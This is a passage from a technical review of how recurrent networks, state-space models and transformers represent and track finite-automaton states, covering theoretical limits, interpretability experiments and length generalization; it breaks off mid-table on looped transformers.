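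Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. Accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from 50 to 100 per cent across a sharp boundary, the phase transition to unlimited generalization. Networks on the low-accuracy side keep their tree of memorized answers, while those on the high-accuracy side have a finite automaton. Training accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two, because every network fitted its training strings.

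The theory treats one pair of vectors at a time and leaves $C$ unknown, so it explains which changes favour merging but not exactly where the boundary lies. It seems to extend beyond parity, since tasks defined by random automata gave similar results. It also suggests that anyone probing for "even" should expect several clusters of hidden vectors, not one.

### What linear recurrences can represent

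The parity network applies a nonlinear function at every step, which makes training slow because the steps have to run one after another. Many newer architectures, including state-space models such as Mamba, leave the nonlinearity out of the recurrence so that a computer can process a long string in parallel. Their update is affine in the hidden state:

$$h_t = A(u_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(u_t),$$

where the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ may depend on the current input $u_t$ but not on the hidden state.

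This change limits which automata the network can run. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) summarize the main results in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*. Merrill and colleagues proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that common state-space models and transformers can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input. Keeping track of five objects through arbitrary reorderings lies outside this class, on the standard assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. A nonlinear recurrent network can do it with a single layer. So carrying a hidden state from step to step does not let these state-space models track every finite automaton. The proof covers models in which $A$ is diagonal or the same for every input.

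Some of these models can't track parity, for a simpler reason. Each 1 in the input has to swap the vectors for "even" and "odd", so $A$ must turn the difference between them into its negative. That requires a negative eigenvalue, but the original Mamba only multiplies by positive numbers. Grazzi and colleagues (2025) proposed allowing negative eigenvalues. A single hidden number that starts at 1 can then track parity if it is multiplied by −1 for every 1 and by 1 for every 0. Counting in threes requires complex numbers, which can represent a rotation by 120 degrees.

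Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, study the same repair in DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network whose matrix is $A = I - \beta k k^\top$ for a vector $k$ of length 1. The original design keeps $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and the repaired one allows values up to 2. For $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the two upper limits give

$$\beta = 1:\; A = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \beta = 2:\; A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

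The network swaps two stored numbers when $\beta = 2$, but when $\beta = 1$ it replaces both with their average, which erases the information about which was which.

Reorderings of three objects add another difficulty, because the order of the swaps matters. Diagonal matrices have the same product in any order, so one diagonal layer cannot track the objects indefinitely. Two layers can, with one recording whether the number of swaps is even or odd and the other rotating a complex number by 120 degrees in a direction that depends on that record.

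### Errors that a linear update cannot correct

A network that can represent an automaton may still lose track of its state. The main theorem of Chung and colleagues concerns input sequences that leave every state of the automaton unchanged, such as two 1s in the parity task or an uneventful step in the coffee task. For an affine network, the effect of the whole sequence is a single affine map, $F(h) = Ah + b$. If the network is exact, $F$ returns the vector $c_q$ for each state $q$ to itself. Subtracting this equation for two states $q$ and $q'$ gives

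$$A(c_q - c_{q'}) = c_q - c_{q'}.$$

So $A$ leaves the difference between any two states unchanged, along with any error in that direction. A smaller $A$ would shrink the error, but it would also shrink the distance between the states by the same factor. A nonlinear update can pull vectors towards each state separately. The neurons that Omlin and Giles designed do this when $H = 7$ by moving high values towards 0.96 and low values towards 0.04.

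Suppose an affine network stores "carrying" as 1 and "no coffee" as 0, with 0.5 as the boundary between them. A small flaw left by training lowers the stored value by 0.005 at each uneventful step. After 60 steps the value is 0.70, which still counts as "carrying". After 100 steps it reaches the boundary, and from then on it counts as "no coffee". In general, the time to failure is about half the distance between the states divided by the drift per step, here $0.5 \times 1/0.005 = 100$. With the same flaw, a neuron with $H = 7$ settles just above 0.95.

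In the coffee task, an affine network can erase earlier errors, because the event "coffee" sends both states to "carrying" and the update can write a fresh 1. Permutation automata have no such resets, which makes them the hardest test. Chung and colleagues used three of them: parity, counting modulo 6 and tracking the order of three objects. They trained networks on strings of up to 60 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The table gives the longest test strings on which networks with one and two layers were still at least 90 per cent accurate. A dash means the network failed to learn the training task.

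| Network | Recurrence | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | affine | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | affine | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| Negative Mamba | affine | 1000 / 1000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | affine | 1000 / 1000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | affine | 1000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1000 |
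| tanh RNN | nonlinear | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 |

Negative Mamba is Mamba with the repair for parity, and Gated DeltaProduct is related to DeltaNet. The token-gated RNN uses a full matrix and a gate that depends only on the input. The tanh RNN is a classic recurrent network that applies a nonlinear function at each step. Negative Mamba is the clearest example of how the two kinds of limit differ. With one layer, it tracks three objects for 100 steps even though it cannot represent that task exactly. It reaches 1,000 steps on parity, which it can represent.

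Parity is an unusually easy case for affine networks. Each 1 reverses the sign of the error, so errors tend to cancel instead of building up in one direction, and having only two states leaves a wide margin between them. The token-gated RNN's 1,000 steps on three objects are a more serious exception, but they come from the best of three training runs. The average was 467 steps, with a standard deviation of 462, whereas the tanh RNN reached 1,000 in every run. The theorem shows that an exact affine network cannot correct errors, but a network with very little drift can still stay accurate for many steps.

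Further measurements support drift as the cause of the failures. Chung and colleagues divided the spread of the hidden vectors within each state by the smallest distance between states. For affine networks tracking three objects, the time when this ratio reached one half predicted the longest successful test, with a correlation of 0.87 on a logarithmic scale. The networks failed somewhat later, when the ratio was close to 1.

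They also added a little noise to the hidden state at step 20. By step 1,000, the one-layer tanh RNN had reduced the disturbance to about five millionths of its original size. In the one-layer token-gated RNN, the disturbance had grown by a factor of 400 billion by step 500. That network still passed the test at step 500 because the distances between its states had grown too.

Only some nonlinear functions provide the correction. The same one-layer network reached 1,000 steps on three objects with tanh, ReLU or taking a maximum, but failed with rescaling of the whole hidden vector. Chung and colleagues suggest that rescaling treats nearly all directions alike and so cannot pull vectors towards particular states, though they call this an intuition and not a proof.

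### Program traces and hidden actions

In these tests, the network learns from the correct state after every symbol. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, which gives them much sparser information about the state. Siems and colleagues adapted the task to this setting using short Python sessions, in which commands shuffle the values of five variables and an occasional print statement reveals part of the result. They trained networks on sessions of up to 64 commands, with at most 8 commands between prints.

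DeltaNet with the extended range for $\beta$ learned the task in all five training runs and remained accurate on longer sessions of 128 commands with a print after every 16. The original DeltaNet did not learn it reliably, and neither did a transformer. The extended-range DeltaNet is still affine, so it cannot correct errors as a tanh RNN can. The sessions may have been too short for this to matter, and each print also gives the network new information about the state.

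Siems and colleagues used an intervention to locate the part of the network that does the tracking. DeltaNet has several heads in each layer, which update separate memories in parallel, and one head in layer 12 kept $\beta$ close to 2 most of the time. When they restricted that head to the original range, accuracy fell sharply. Restricting the other heads in the layer made no difference. This is good evidence that the network relies on the head's ability to swap stored values, but it does not fully test use as defined earlier, because the experiment disabled the update instead of changing one state into another.

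The sessions also show every command, but a real program may swap two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. The reader then cannot know the state and can at best keep a probability for each possible state. When a print rules out some states, the correct update sets their probabilities to zero and divides the others by their sum. An affine update cannot perform that division. The output layer can do it instead, but then the stored numbers keep shrinking.

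Siems and colleagues give an example with three states, whose probabilities start at (0, 1/2, 1/2). A hidden action moves the system to the first state with probability 1/2, so the stored numbers become (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). A print then rules out the first state, leaving (0, 1/4, 1/4). The correct probabilities are again (0, 1/2, 1/2), but the stored numbers have halved. After about 150 rounds, they are too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A nonlinear network can avoid this by rescaling them each round.

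A more compact method stores separate probabilities for what each variable contains, so that a print can reset the probability of the value it reveals to 1. This works if the prints regularly cover all the variables. If they keep revealing the same one, the numbers stored for the others can still shrink to zero.

Siems and colleagues conclude that linear networks can be worse than nonlinear ones when actions are hidden. Their argument covers these two natural ways of storing the probabilities, and they report no experiment comparing trained linear and nonlinear networks on such tasks. The difficulty also depends on how much of the state the network sees. If a print reveals the entire state, an affine update can replace the old numbers with the correct state.

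## How transformers compute automaton states in a few layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. If each layer applied the transition rule once, an input of 100 symbols would need 100 layers. Liu and colleagues describe networks with far fewer layers and prove that they compute the states exactly. The width of these networks, roughly the number of activations at each position, may grow at most polynomially with input length. Without that limit the result would be trivial, because a wide enough network could store the answer to every possible input.

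### Combining transitions in pairs

Each input symbol defines a map from old states to new ones. In the coffee task, the event "coffee" maps both "no coffee" and "carrying" to "carrying" and leaves "delivered" unchanged. Two maps in a row combine into a single map, which a network can compute without knowing the current state. Adjacent maps can be grouped in any way, so the network can combine many pairs at the same time.

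Suppose the eight events of an episode are office, none, coffee, none, none, none, none, office. The table shows where each block of events leads from each possible state.

| Round | Events | From "no coffee" | From "carrying" | From "delivered" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2: office, none | no coffee | delivered | delivered |
| 1 | 3–4: coffee, none | carrying | carrying | delivered |
| 1 | 5–6: none, none | no coffee | carrying | delivered |
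| 1 | 7–8: none, office | no coffee | delivered | delivered |
| 2 | 1–4 | carrying | delivered | delivered |
| 2 | 5–8 | no coffee | delivered | delivered |
| 3 | 1–8 | delivered | delivered | delivered |

The agent starts in "no coffee", so the last row gives "delivered". Each further round doubles the number of events covered, so $T$ events take about $\log_2 T$ rounds. Seven rounds are enough for 100 events, and ten are enough for 1,000.

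The network of Liu and colleagues performs one round per layer, at every position at once, because it must give the state after every event. After round $r$, each position holds the map for the latest $2^r$ events, ending with its own. In round $r$, one attention head copies the map already stored at the position, and another copies the map stored $2^{r-1}$ positions earlier. The feed-forward part of the layer, a small network that works on each position separately, then composes the two maps. Near the start of the input, the second head reads from padding, whose maps send every state to the start state. The network uses $2|Q| + 2$ numbers per position for an automaton with $|Q|$ states. The coffee task needs eight, three for each of the two maps and two to encode the position.

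Position 8 holds a state only after the last round. After two rounds, it holds the map for events 5 to 8, which sends one starting state to "no coffee" and the others to "delivered".

### Counters and memories

Parity needs only one layer, because the state depends on how many 1s have appeared so far. But attention computes a weighted average, so equal weights give the fraction of 1s, not their number. Two 1s among four symbols and three among six both give one half, even though their parities differ.

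The construction uses a padding position to absorb the spare attention weight, so each symbol has a weight of $1/(2T)$ however many symbols have come before. If the maximum length $T$ is 8 and the input begins 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, then at the fifth position the five symbols receive 5/16 of the weight and the padding receives the other 11/16. The three 1s make the attention output 3/16, which the feed-forward part looks up in a table to return "odd".

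The same design can count modulo any number. But its table needs an entry for every possible count, so a trained network may give wrong answers for counts that were rare or absent in training. The value that attention passes on also contains more information than the automaton's state, since three 1s and five 1s give different values but leave a parity automaton in the same state.

One layer is also enough for a memory, an automaton in which some symbols write a new state and all others leave the old one in place. The current state is whatever the latest write put there, so attention only has to find that write. The attention score for position $j$ is

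$$c\left(\frac{j}{T} - b_j\right),$$

where $b_j$ is 1 if the symbol at $j$ writes nothing and 0 if it writes a state. Only writes score above zero, and later ones score higher. If the constant $c$ is large enough, the latest write gets nearly all the attention.

### Building larger automata from these parts

In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a chain of simpler automata can simulate any finite automaton. Each automaton in the chain reads the input symbol and the states of the automata before it. Each is either a memory or an automaton that permutes its states. If the permuting automata break down further into modular counters, the original automaton is called solvable.

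The coffee task needs two memories and no counter. The first switches from "no" to "yes" at the event "coffee". The second switches to "yes" at the event "office" if the first is at "yes". Together they give the machine's three states. A transformer needs only two successive look-ups to compute them, whether the episode has eight events or 8,000.

Counters can work together in the same way. For example, a token sits on a ring of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. It moves one cell in its current direction at "advance" and turns round at "reverse". One counter tracks whether the number of reversals so far is even or odd, which gives the direction. The second uses this direction to add or subtract 1 for each advance, and takes the total modulo 4. For "advance, reverse, advance, advance" from cell 0, the total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is 3 modulo 4, so the token ends in cell 3.

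Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any solvable automaton at a depth that does not depend on input length. The transformer implements each component in the chain and feeds its state to the next. Its depth is at most of order $|Q|^2 \log |Q|$, but it must be wide, because the chain can have up to $2^{|Q|}$ components and some layers must be far wider still. For an automaton with many states, combining transitions in pairs is therefore usually more efficient, even though the depth then grows with the input. The theorem does not establish whether training would find the chain construction.

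### Two layers for a walk between walls

Some automata have much shallower solutions than this general method. One example is a walker on a line of cells who steps left or right, and stays put if a wall blocks the step. Without walls, the walker's cell would be the starting cell plus the running sum of the moves, counting right as +1 and left as −1. With walls, the sum is wrong because it includes blocked moves. A network could instead start the sum at the walker's last visit to a wall, but it would first have to determine when that visit happened.

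To find the walker's current cell from the running sums, one looks back from the present until the sums have taken as many different values as there are cells. In this stretch, one finds the most recent occurrences of the highest and lowest sums. If the lowest is more recent, the walker was at the left wall at that moment, and if the highest is more recent, the walker was at the right wall. The table shows an example with four cells, numbered 0 to 3, and a walker who starts in cell 0.

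| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | right | left | left | left | right | right | left |
| Running sum | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Actual cell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Looking back from step 7, we find four different sums only when we reach step 1. The sum is highest at step 1 and lowest at step 4, so the walker was at the left wall at step 4. The sum has risen by 1 since then, so the walker is now in cell 1.

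To see why this works, imagine a second walker who is at the right wall after step 1 and then makes the same moves as the real walker. From then until step 4, the sum falls by exactly the distance between the walls and never leaves that range, so no wall blocks the second walker, who ends up at the left wall. The real walker was no further right after step 1, and two walkers making the same moves cannot overtake each other, so the real walker must be at the left wall too.

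A transformer can do all this with two attention layers, however many cells the line has. The first layer adds up the moves. In the second, each head searches for the latest position at which the sum differed from the current sum by a particular amount, and the feed-forward part compares the positions the heads find. The feed-forward part has to become deeper or much wider as the line gets longer, unless the architecture includes an operation for taking a maximum.

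### Where constant depth fails

The general method fails for automata whose permutations do not break down into counters. The smallest such group is the 60 even permutations of five objects, which are those that an even number of swaps can produce. The permutations of any automaton that reorders four or fewer objects do break down into counters.

Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of constant depth can track a non-solvable automaton on inputs of every length, unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. The theorem assumes that the width grows at most polynomially with input length, and the number of digits in each activation at most logarithmically. Like the state-space models of the previous section, such a transformer can only solve problems in TC⁰. Barrington showed in 1986 that tracking a non-solvable automaton is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a constant-depth solution would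 put all of NC¹ inside TC⁰.

The limit is on how depth grows with input length, and it allows fairly shallow networks for inputs of moderate length. Combining transitions in pairs works for every finite automaton, including one that tracks reorderings of five objects, and takes seven rounds for 100 symbols.

### What training finds

To see whether training finds such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata. The networks read random strings of 100 symbols and learned to output the state after each symbol. There were more than $10^{30}$ possible strings, so the networks could not memorize them all. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs at some depth predicted over 99 per cent of the states correctly on new strings of the same length. These were shortcut solutions, because a network with at most 16 layers cannot apply the transition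 rule 100 times one after another.

The table gives the accuracy of the best run and the median run, in per cent.

| Task | 2 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on nine cells | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Parity | 99.8 / 83.0 | 99.7 / 84.9 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Ring of four cells with reversals | 98.0 / 63.6 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Order of four objects | 17.6 / 15.1 | 72.5 / 43.6 | 99.9 / 97.8 |
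| Order of five objects | 11.8 / 11.0 | 51.8 / 37.6 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

Training was unreliable. Two layers are enough for a good solution to parity, but the median run did not find one even with eight. Accuracy sometimes fell as training continued, and adding layers could also lower it. On a task made of three separate parities, the best run reached 100 per cent with 10 layers but only 80.6 per cent with 16.

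Harder automata generally needed more layers, as the theory suggests, but the depths did not match the theory closely. For the order of five objects, the best run first exceeded 99 per cent accuracy with 13 layers, almost twice what the pairwise construction needs. The best run needed 10 layers for the even permutations of four objects but only seven for those of five, even though only the four-object permutations are solvable. Liu and colleagues suggest that the labels for five objects may give the network more information to learn from. The depth at which training succeeds is therefore a poor guide to the algorithm a network has learned.

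Liu and colleagues also examined the attention patterns of a four-layer network that had learned the walk between walls. In the first layer, attention was spread evenly over earlier moves, as expected for computing a sum. Some heads in the last layer attended strongly to the moments when the walker was at a wall and ignored everything before the latest one. Both patterns closely match the two-layer construction. But an attention pattern shows only where a head gets its information, not what the network computes from it. Liu and colleagues could interpret only a few simple models, and they do not claim that their networks implement the constructions in their proofs.

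These networks were trained with the correct state as a label after every symbol, which an agent learning from reward does not get. In other experiments, with strings of 40 symbols, the labels gave only part of the state, such as whether the walker was at a wall or where one of the five objects was. The best runs still predicted at least 99.6 per cent of these labels correctly. But when the training data gave the order of five objects at only a small share of positions, the transformers became much less accurate, while an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, did not.

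### Two ways to track permutations

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) provides the clearest evidence about which algorithm a trained transformer uses. The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models to track the order of three or five objects through 100 reorderings. Most of the detailed analysis is of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters that had already learned to predict ordinary text.

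They mainly used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They changed the first reordering in a sequence, which changed the final order. Then they ran the network on the changed sequence but, at one layer, replaced the activations at all positions up to some point with those from the original sequence. If the network then gave the original answer, the information it still needed about the first reordering was at those positions in that layer.

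Repeating this at every layer shows how the information travels towards the last position. It moves one position per layer in a step-by-step solution, but reaches the last position within a few layers in a constant-depth solution, however long the input. If the network combines transitions in pairs, the distance doubles with each layer. In the example with eight events, position 2 draws on position 1, position 4 then draws on position 2, and position 8 draws on position 4 in the last round. Restoring the original answer therefore requires replacing the activations up to position 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on the layer.

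Probes provide a second test. The number of positions at which a probe can decode the current order grows by one with each layer if the model works step by step, and doubles with each layer if it combines steps in pairs.

The trained models fell into the same two groups under patching and probing. Models in one group showed the doubling pattern in both tests. Li and colleagues call the method these models use the associative algorithm, because it relies on the fact that the reorderings can be grouped in any way without changing the result.

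The other models first computed whether the total reordering was even or odd, which for three objects narrows six possible orders to three. They then worked out the rest with the doubling pattern. In these parity-first models, patching a middle range of layers and positions restored the original answer except for its parity. When replacing the first reordering left the parity of the final order unchanged, the patching results looked like those of the associative models, but when the parity changed, they looked like a constant-depth solution, with the parity computed at about layers 3 to 5.

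Other measurements support the distinction. Probes could read the parity from early layers of the parity-first models, but only from the last layer of the associative models, if at all. With three objects, once the parity was available, the probes gave the correct order a probability of about one third, as expected from parity alone. The parity-first models also had attention heads that attended more to odd reorderings than to even ones. In one of these models, a head showed this preference significantly at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative models showed it at more than about 6 per cent.

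Both the associative and the parity-first models were accurate up to about the length of the training sequences and then failed abruptly, but the associative models generally stayed accurate for longer. The associative models' predictions of parity and of the full order failed at the same length. The parity-first models still predicted parity correctly at lengths where they got the order wrong, which fits with them computing parity and order separately.

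Accuracy on sequences like those in training does not show whether a model uses the associative or the parity-first method. Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned. GPT-2 models divided roughly evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the associative method if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity-first method if they had not. Training models first to predict only parity pushed both families towards the parity-first method, which suggests that a feature that is easy to learn early on can shape the final algorithm.

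Li and colleagues found no sign of a step-by-step solution. They also found no purely constant-depth solution, even for three objects, where one is possible. They point out that an algorithm's signature is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a network uses it, so the trained networks may do something more complicated than either method. Still, the results from patching, probes and errors on longer sequences agree, which is good evidence that these networks combine reorderings in growing blocks.

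### Objects in boxes

Unlike those models, the ones in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had no special training in state tracking. They read a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to put objects into boxes, remove them or move them between boxes. The text ended with "Box 1 contains the", and the model had to continue it.

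The researchers trained probes on the activations at that last word. One set was trained to predict the location of every object. For CodeLlama-13B, its accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12). Another set was trained to predict only whether an object was in the box in question, and its accuracy reached almost 0.9 (chance was about 0.5). Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Apparently the models gathered the contents of one box when asked about it, without keeping a record of all seven.

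Tang and colleagues found little evidence that the models updated each box as they read the instruction about it. When they probed the box number at the end of each instruction in CodeLlama, the probe was 88 per cent accurate, but only because most objects are not in any given box. Its predictions that an object was in the box were right 13 per cent of the time, and it found only 29 per cent of the objects that were there. The models also did not work through the changes one layer at a time after the question, since the box's earlier contents did not become readable in earlier layers than its final contents.

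This differs from what Li and colleagues found, probably because the tasks differ. When each instruction names the object it affects, the latest instruction about an object is enough to determine where it is. In the terms used above, each object has its own memory, which a transformer can read with a single look-up. A permutation task has no instructions that overwrite earlier ones in this way, because every reordering affects the final order.

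CodeLlama used even this look-up incorrectly. It marked a removed object with a signal that made it less likely to name that object, whichever box the question was about. When Tang and colleagues erased the signal at the object's name, the model listed the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. In the original test, each object appears in only one box, so suppressing a removed object for every box gives the right answer. They therefore wrote new cases in which this would give the wrong answer.

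| New case | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Text removes an object from a box that does not contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object and one loses it | 56% | 27% |
| Text removes an object and later puts it back | 62% | 1% |

The figures measure how often the model wrongly left out the object. In the first two cases, erasing the signal restored the object in 59 to 74 per cent of the failures, so the signal was a major cause of these errors. Erasing it helped less often when the text put an object back, where the order of the instructions also matters.

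Neither model was good at the task. In the set-up used for the probes, CodeLlama gave the exact contents of non-empty boxes at most 29 per cent of the time. Llama gave the exact contents at most 56 per cent of the time when empty boxes were included, though it did much better after seeing two worked examples. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and they answered without writing down intermediate steps. The results therefore show that a language model can answer such questions without a running record, but they do not show that stronger models lack one.

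### What a probe for the running state can miss

A transformer may thus give the right final state without having held the state at each step. Suppose it solves the coffee task by combining events in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. After the second layer, position 8 holds only the combined effect of events 5 to 8, which is compatible with both "no coffee" and "delivered". A probe for the machine's state would fail there but succeed one layer later.

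Probing every layer is enough for networks that learned to output the state after each symbol, but an agent only has to choose actions. In a corridor where the agent moves the same way with or without coffee, a transformer with access to the whole episode could wait until the corridor ends to compute the stage. A probe trained on all steps could then recover the stage poorly even though the agent never makes a mistake. It is better to probe at the steps where the right action depends on the stage, and to look for the quantities that a shortcut would use, such as a count or the position of the latest coffee event.

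The taxi transformer that Beckmann and colleagues studied seems to keep a running state, updating its position from one move to the next, so an experimenter has to consider that a transformer might work with or without one.

The effect of an intervention also depends on whether the network carries the task state from step to step. If it does, changing "carrying" to "no coffee" at one step should affect its later actions. But if the network recomputes the state from the coffee event each time it uses it, the same edit will have no effect on later steps, even though the network does use the task state. To change later actions, the experimenter would have to edit the activations at the coffee event or the state the network computes when it chooses an action.

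## Why shortcut solutions fail on longer inputs, and what repairs them

Researchers use the word "shortcut" in two senses. The shortcut solutions in the previous section are fast and may be exactly right. In much of the neural network literature, a shortcut is a proxy that gives the right answers on the training data and wrong ones elsewhere. Liu and colleagues point out that a fast solution can become this kind of proxy if the network learns the fast computation only for the cases that training covers.

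### Counts the network has never seen

The counting solution to parity, for example, adds up the 1s and looks up whether the total is odd. In a random string of 100 symbols, with equal chances of 0 and 1, the total averages 50 and has a standard deviation of 5. Fewer than one string in $10^{16}$ contains 90 or more 1s, so even millions of training strings will not include one. Given such a string, the attention layer may still count correctly, but the network has never learned to map a total that high to odd or even.

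The automaton has only two states and four transitions, and a typical training string uses each transition many times. A network that applied the transition rule symbol by symbol would therefore have all the training examples it needs. The counting network uses about a hundred possible counts in place of the two states, and it needs examples of each.

A network can also fail when a count that was common in training appears at an unusual position. If a network is trained to output the state after every symbol, its training data includes counts of 3, but nearly always near the start of the string. If it has learned to associate low counts with early positions, it may output the wrong state at the end of a long string with only three 1s.

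### Changed frequencies, longer strings and missing labels

To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues trained transformers and an LSTM on parity strings of 40 symbols, half of them 1s on average. They then tested the models on strings of the same length, varying the chance of a 1 from 5 to 95 per cent. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as this chance moved away from one half, while the LSTM made no errors. When the chance is 90 per cent, a typical string has 1s in 36 of its 40 positions, and only about one training string in 11 million has at least that many.

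Accuracy also fell as the number of 1s in a string moved away from the usual, as the explanation predicts. It fell more for low counts than for high ones. Training with randomly shifted positions greatly improved the results for low counts, which suggests that the networks had tied counts to positions. This is good evidence that the networks count, although it comes only from their behaviour.

Liu and colleagues also tested models with the same training length of 40 on longer strings, of up to 128 symbols. The tasks were parity and matching two kinds of brackets nested up to four deep. The LSTM was again perfect, and the transformers again made errors, with their accuracy dropping sharply beyond the training length.

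Transformers fail on longer inputs partly because of their position encoding, which marks where each symbol is in the input. A network trained on inputs of up to 40 symbols has never been trained on the encoding for position 41. Adding a random number of up to 400 to all positions in each training batch gives the network practice with later positions. This helped considerably, as did removing the encoding altogether. Neither change made the transformers perfect, so unfamiliar positions cannot be the only cause.

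Results at the training length poorly predicted which position encoding would work better on longer strings. On the nine-cell walk between walls, the usual sinusoidal encoding did about as well at 40 symbols as one that grows with position, but clearly worse at 80.

The LSTM's advantage with sparse labels, described in the previous section, depended on the task. It was large when the models had to track the order of five objects, but on parity the transformers did as well with few labels as with many.

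These are early results on small networks trained from scratch. But the pretrained language models that learned to track reorderings, described in the previous section, also failed abruptly on inputs longer than those they were trained on, so larger size and pretraining did not solve the problem there. Transformers can generalize to longer inputs on some tasks, and later work has made it much easier to predict which ones.

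### Which tasks transformers generalize on

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) bases its prediction on a small programming language called C-RASP. A program in this language can check the current symbol, count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the answers with "and", "or" and "not". It cannot tell whether a count is odd or even.

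The coffee task has a short C-RASP program, which needs two counts:

- $C$, the number of "coffee" events so far;
- $D$, the number of "office" events so far that occurred when $C$ was at least 1.

The machine is in "delivered" if $D \geq 1$, in "carrying" if $C \geq 1$ and $D = 0$, and in "no coffee" otherwise. The same program works for episodes of any length.

No C-RASP program can compute parity or even a simple memory. Suppose a robot reads the events "pick up", "put down" and "nothing", and its hand is full if the last event other than "nothing" was "pick up". If "pick up" and "put down" always alternate, a program can tell whether the hand is full by comparing their counts. If "pick up" can occur twice in a row with no further effect, this comparison no longer works, and Huang and colleagues prove that no other C-RASP program does. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025)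 uses this result to explain why transformers keep making occasional errors on memory tasks.

This is consistent with the earlier construction, in which one attention layer finds the latest write to a memory. That construction fixes a maximum length $T$ in advance. The scores of neighbouring positions differ by only $c/T$, so $c$ has to grow with $T$. The look-up table for parity has to grow too. Each maximum length therefore needs its own network, and training on short strings does not produce the network needed for long ones.

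Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an idealized learner. For each length $n$, the learner chooses among transformers that can take inputs of up to $n$ symbols and are correct on all inputs of up to $n/2$ symbols. It picks one that is close to the simplest, measured by depth, number of heads, numerical precision and size of weights. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once $n$ is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to $n$ symbols.

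The program limits how complex an algorithm the learner needs to consider, and only finitely many different algorithms fall within that limit. Every wrong algorithm among them makes a mistake at some finite length, so the learner discards it once training reaches that length. Ordinary training does not search this way, and the theorem does not establish how long the training inputs must be.

The predictions have nevertheless held up well. Huang and colleagues took 17 tasks defined by finite automata, found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized to strings of 101 to 150 symbols on the 13 tasks and failed on the rest. (The programs and the transformers could use limited information about position.)

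Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, give a procedure that decides whether any given finite automaton has an equivalent C-RASP program. To check it, they trained networks on 125 languages with strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on languages that have a program and fell sharply on the others. For each language, they chose the network settings that did best on the longest strings and plotted the best successful run, so the results show what training can achieve rather than how a typical run performs.

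The procedure can separate languages that look almost the same. For example, one language contains the strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and another contains the strings built from "ab" and "aabb". Transformers behave very differently on longer strings from the two languages.

The second language has a hidden memory requirement. Suppose the automaton is partway through a block and has read either "a" or "aab" of it. In both cases, reading "ba" completes the block and leaves the automaton having read "a" of the next one, whereas reading "baab" leaves it having read "aab". Each string overwrites the automaton's earlier state, as "pick up" and "put down" do. Comparing the numbers of a's and b's does not help, because each string has as many a's as b's. No C-RASP program can handle an automaton with a pair of strings like this, and the first language has no such pair.

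Transformers fail to generalize on parity even when a string may contain at most 50 1s. This seemed to contradict the theory, because a C-RASP program can solve this version by checking whether the number of 1s is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose that the size of the program explains the failure. They prove that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in that size.

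The program for capped parity needs one check for every even count, so the theorem's upper bound on the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the cap. A program that checks only whether the count exceeds 50 is tiny because it only stores the number 50, and transformers generalize almost perfectly on such tasks. However, an upper bound doesn't prove that capped parity actually needs that many examples.

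### Running the same layers in a loop

If a fixed number of layers pushes a transformer towards shortcuts, one remedy is to run the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested such looped transformers on a task in which five people each hold a coloured ball and swap balls in pairs. The network had to predict who held which ball at the end, with no labels for the stages in between. Training used 2 to 10 swaps, and the network ran its loop once per swap.

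The table gives the percentage of test cases in which all five answers were right, averaged over three training runs. Random guessing among the possible orders would score 0.8%.

| Layers in the loop | Form of each swap | Position encoding | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
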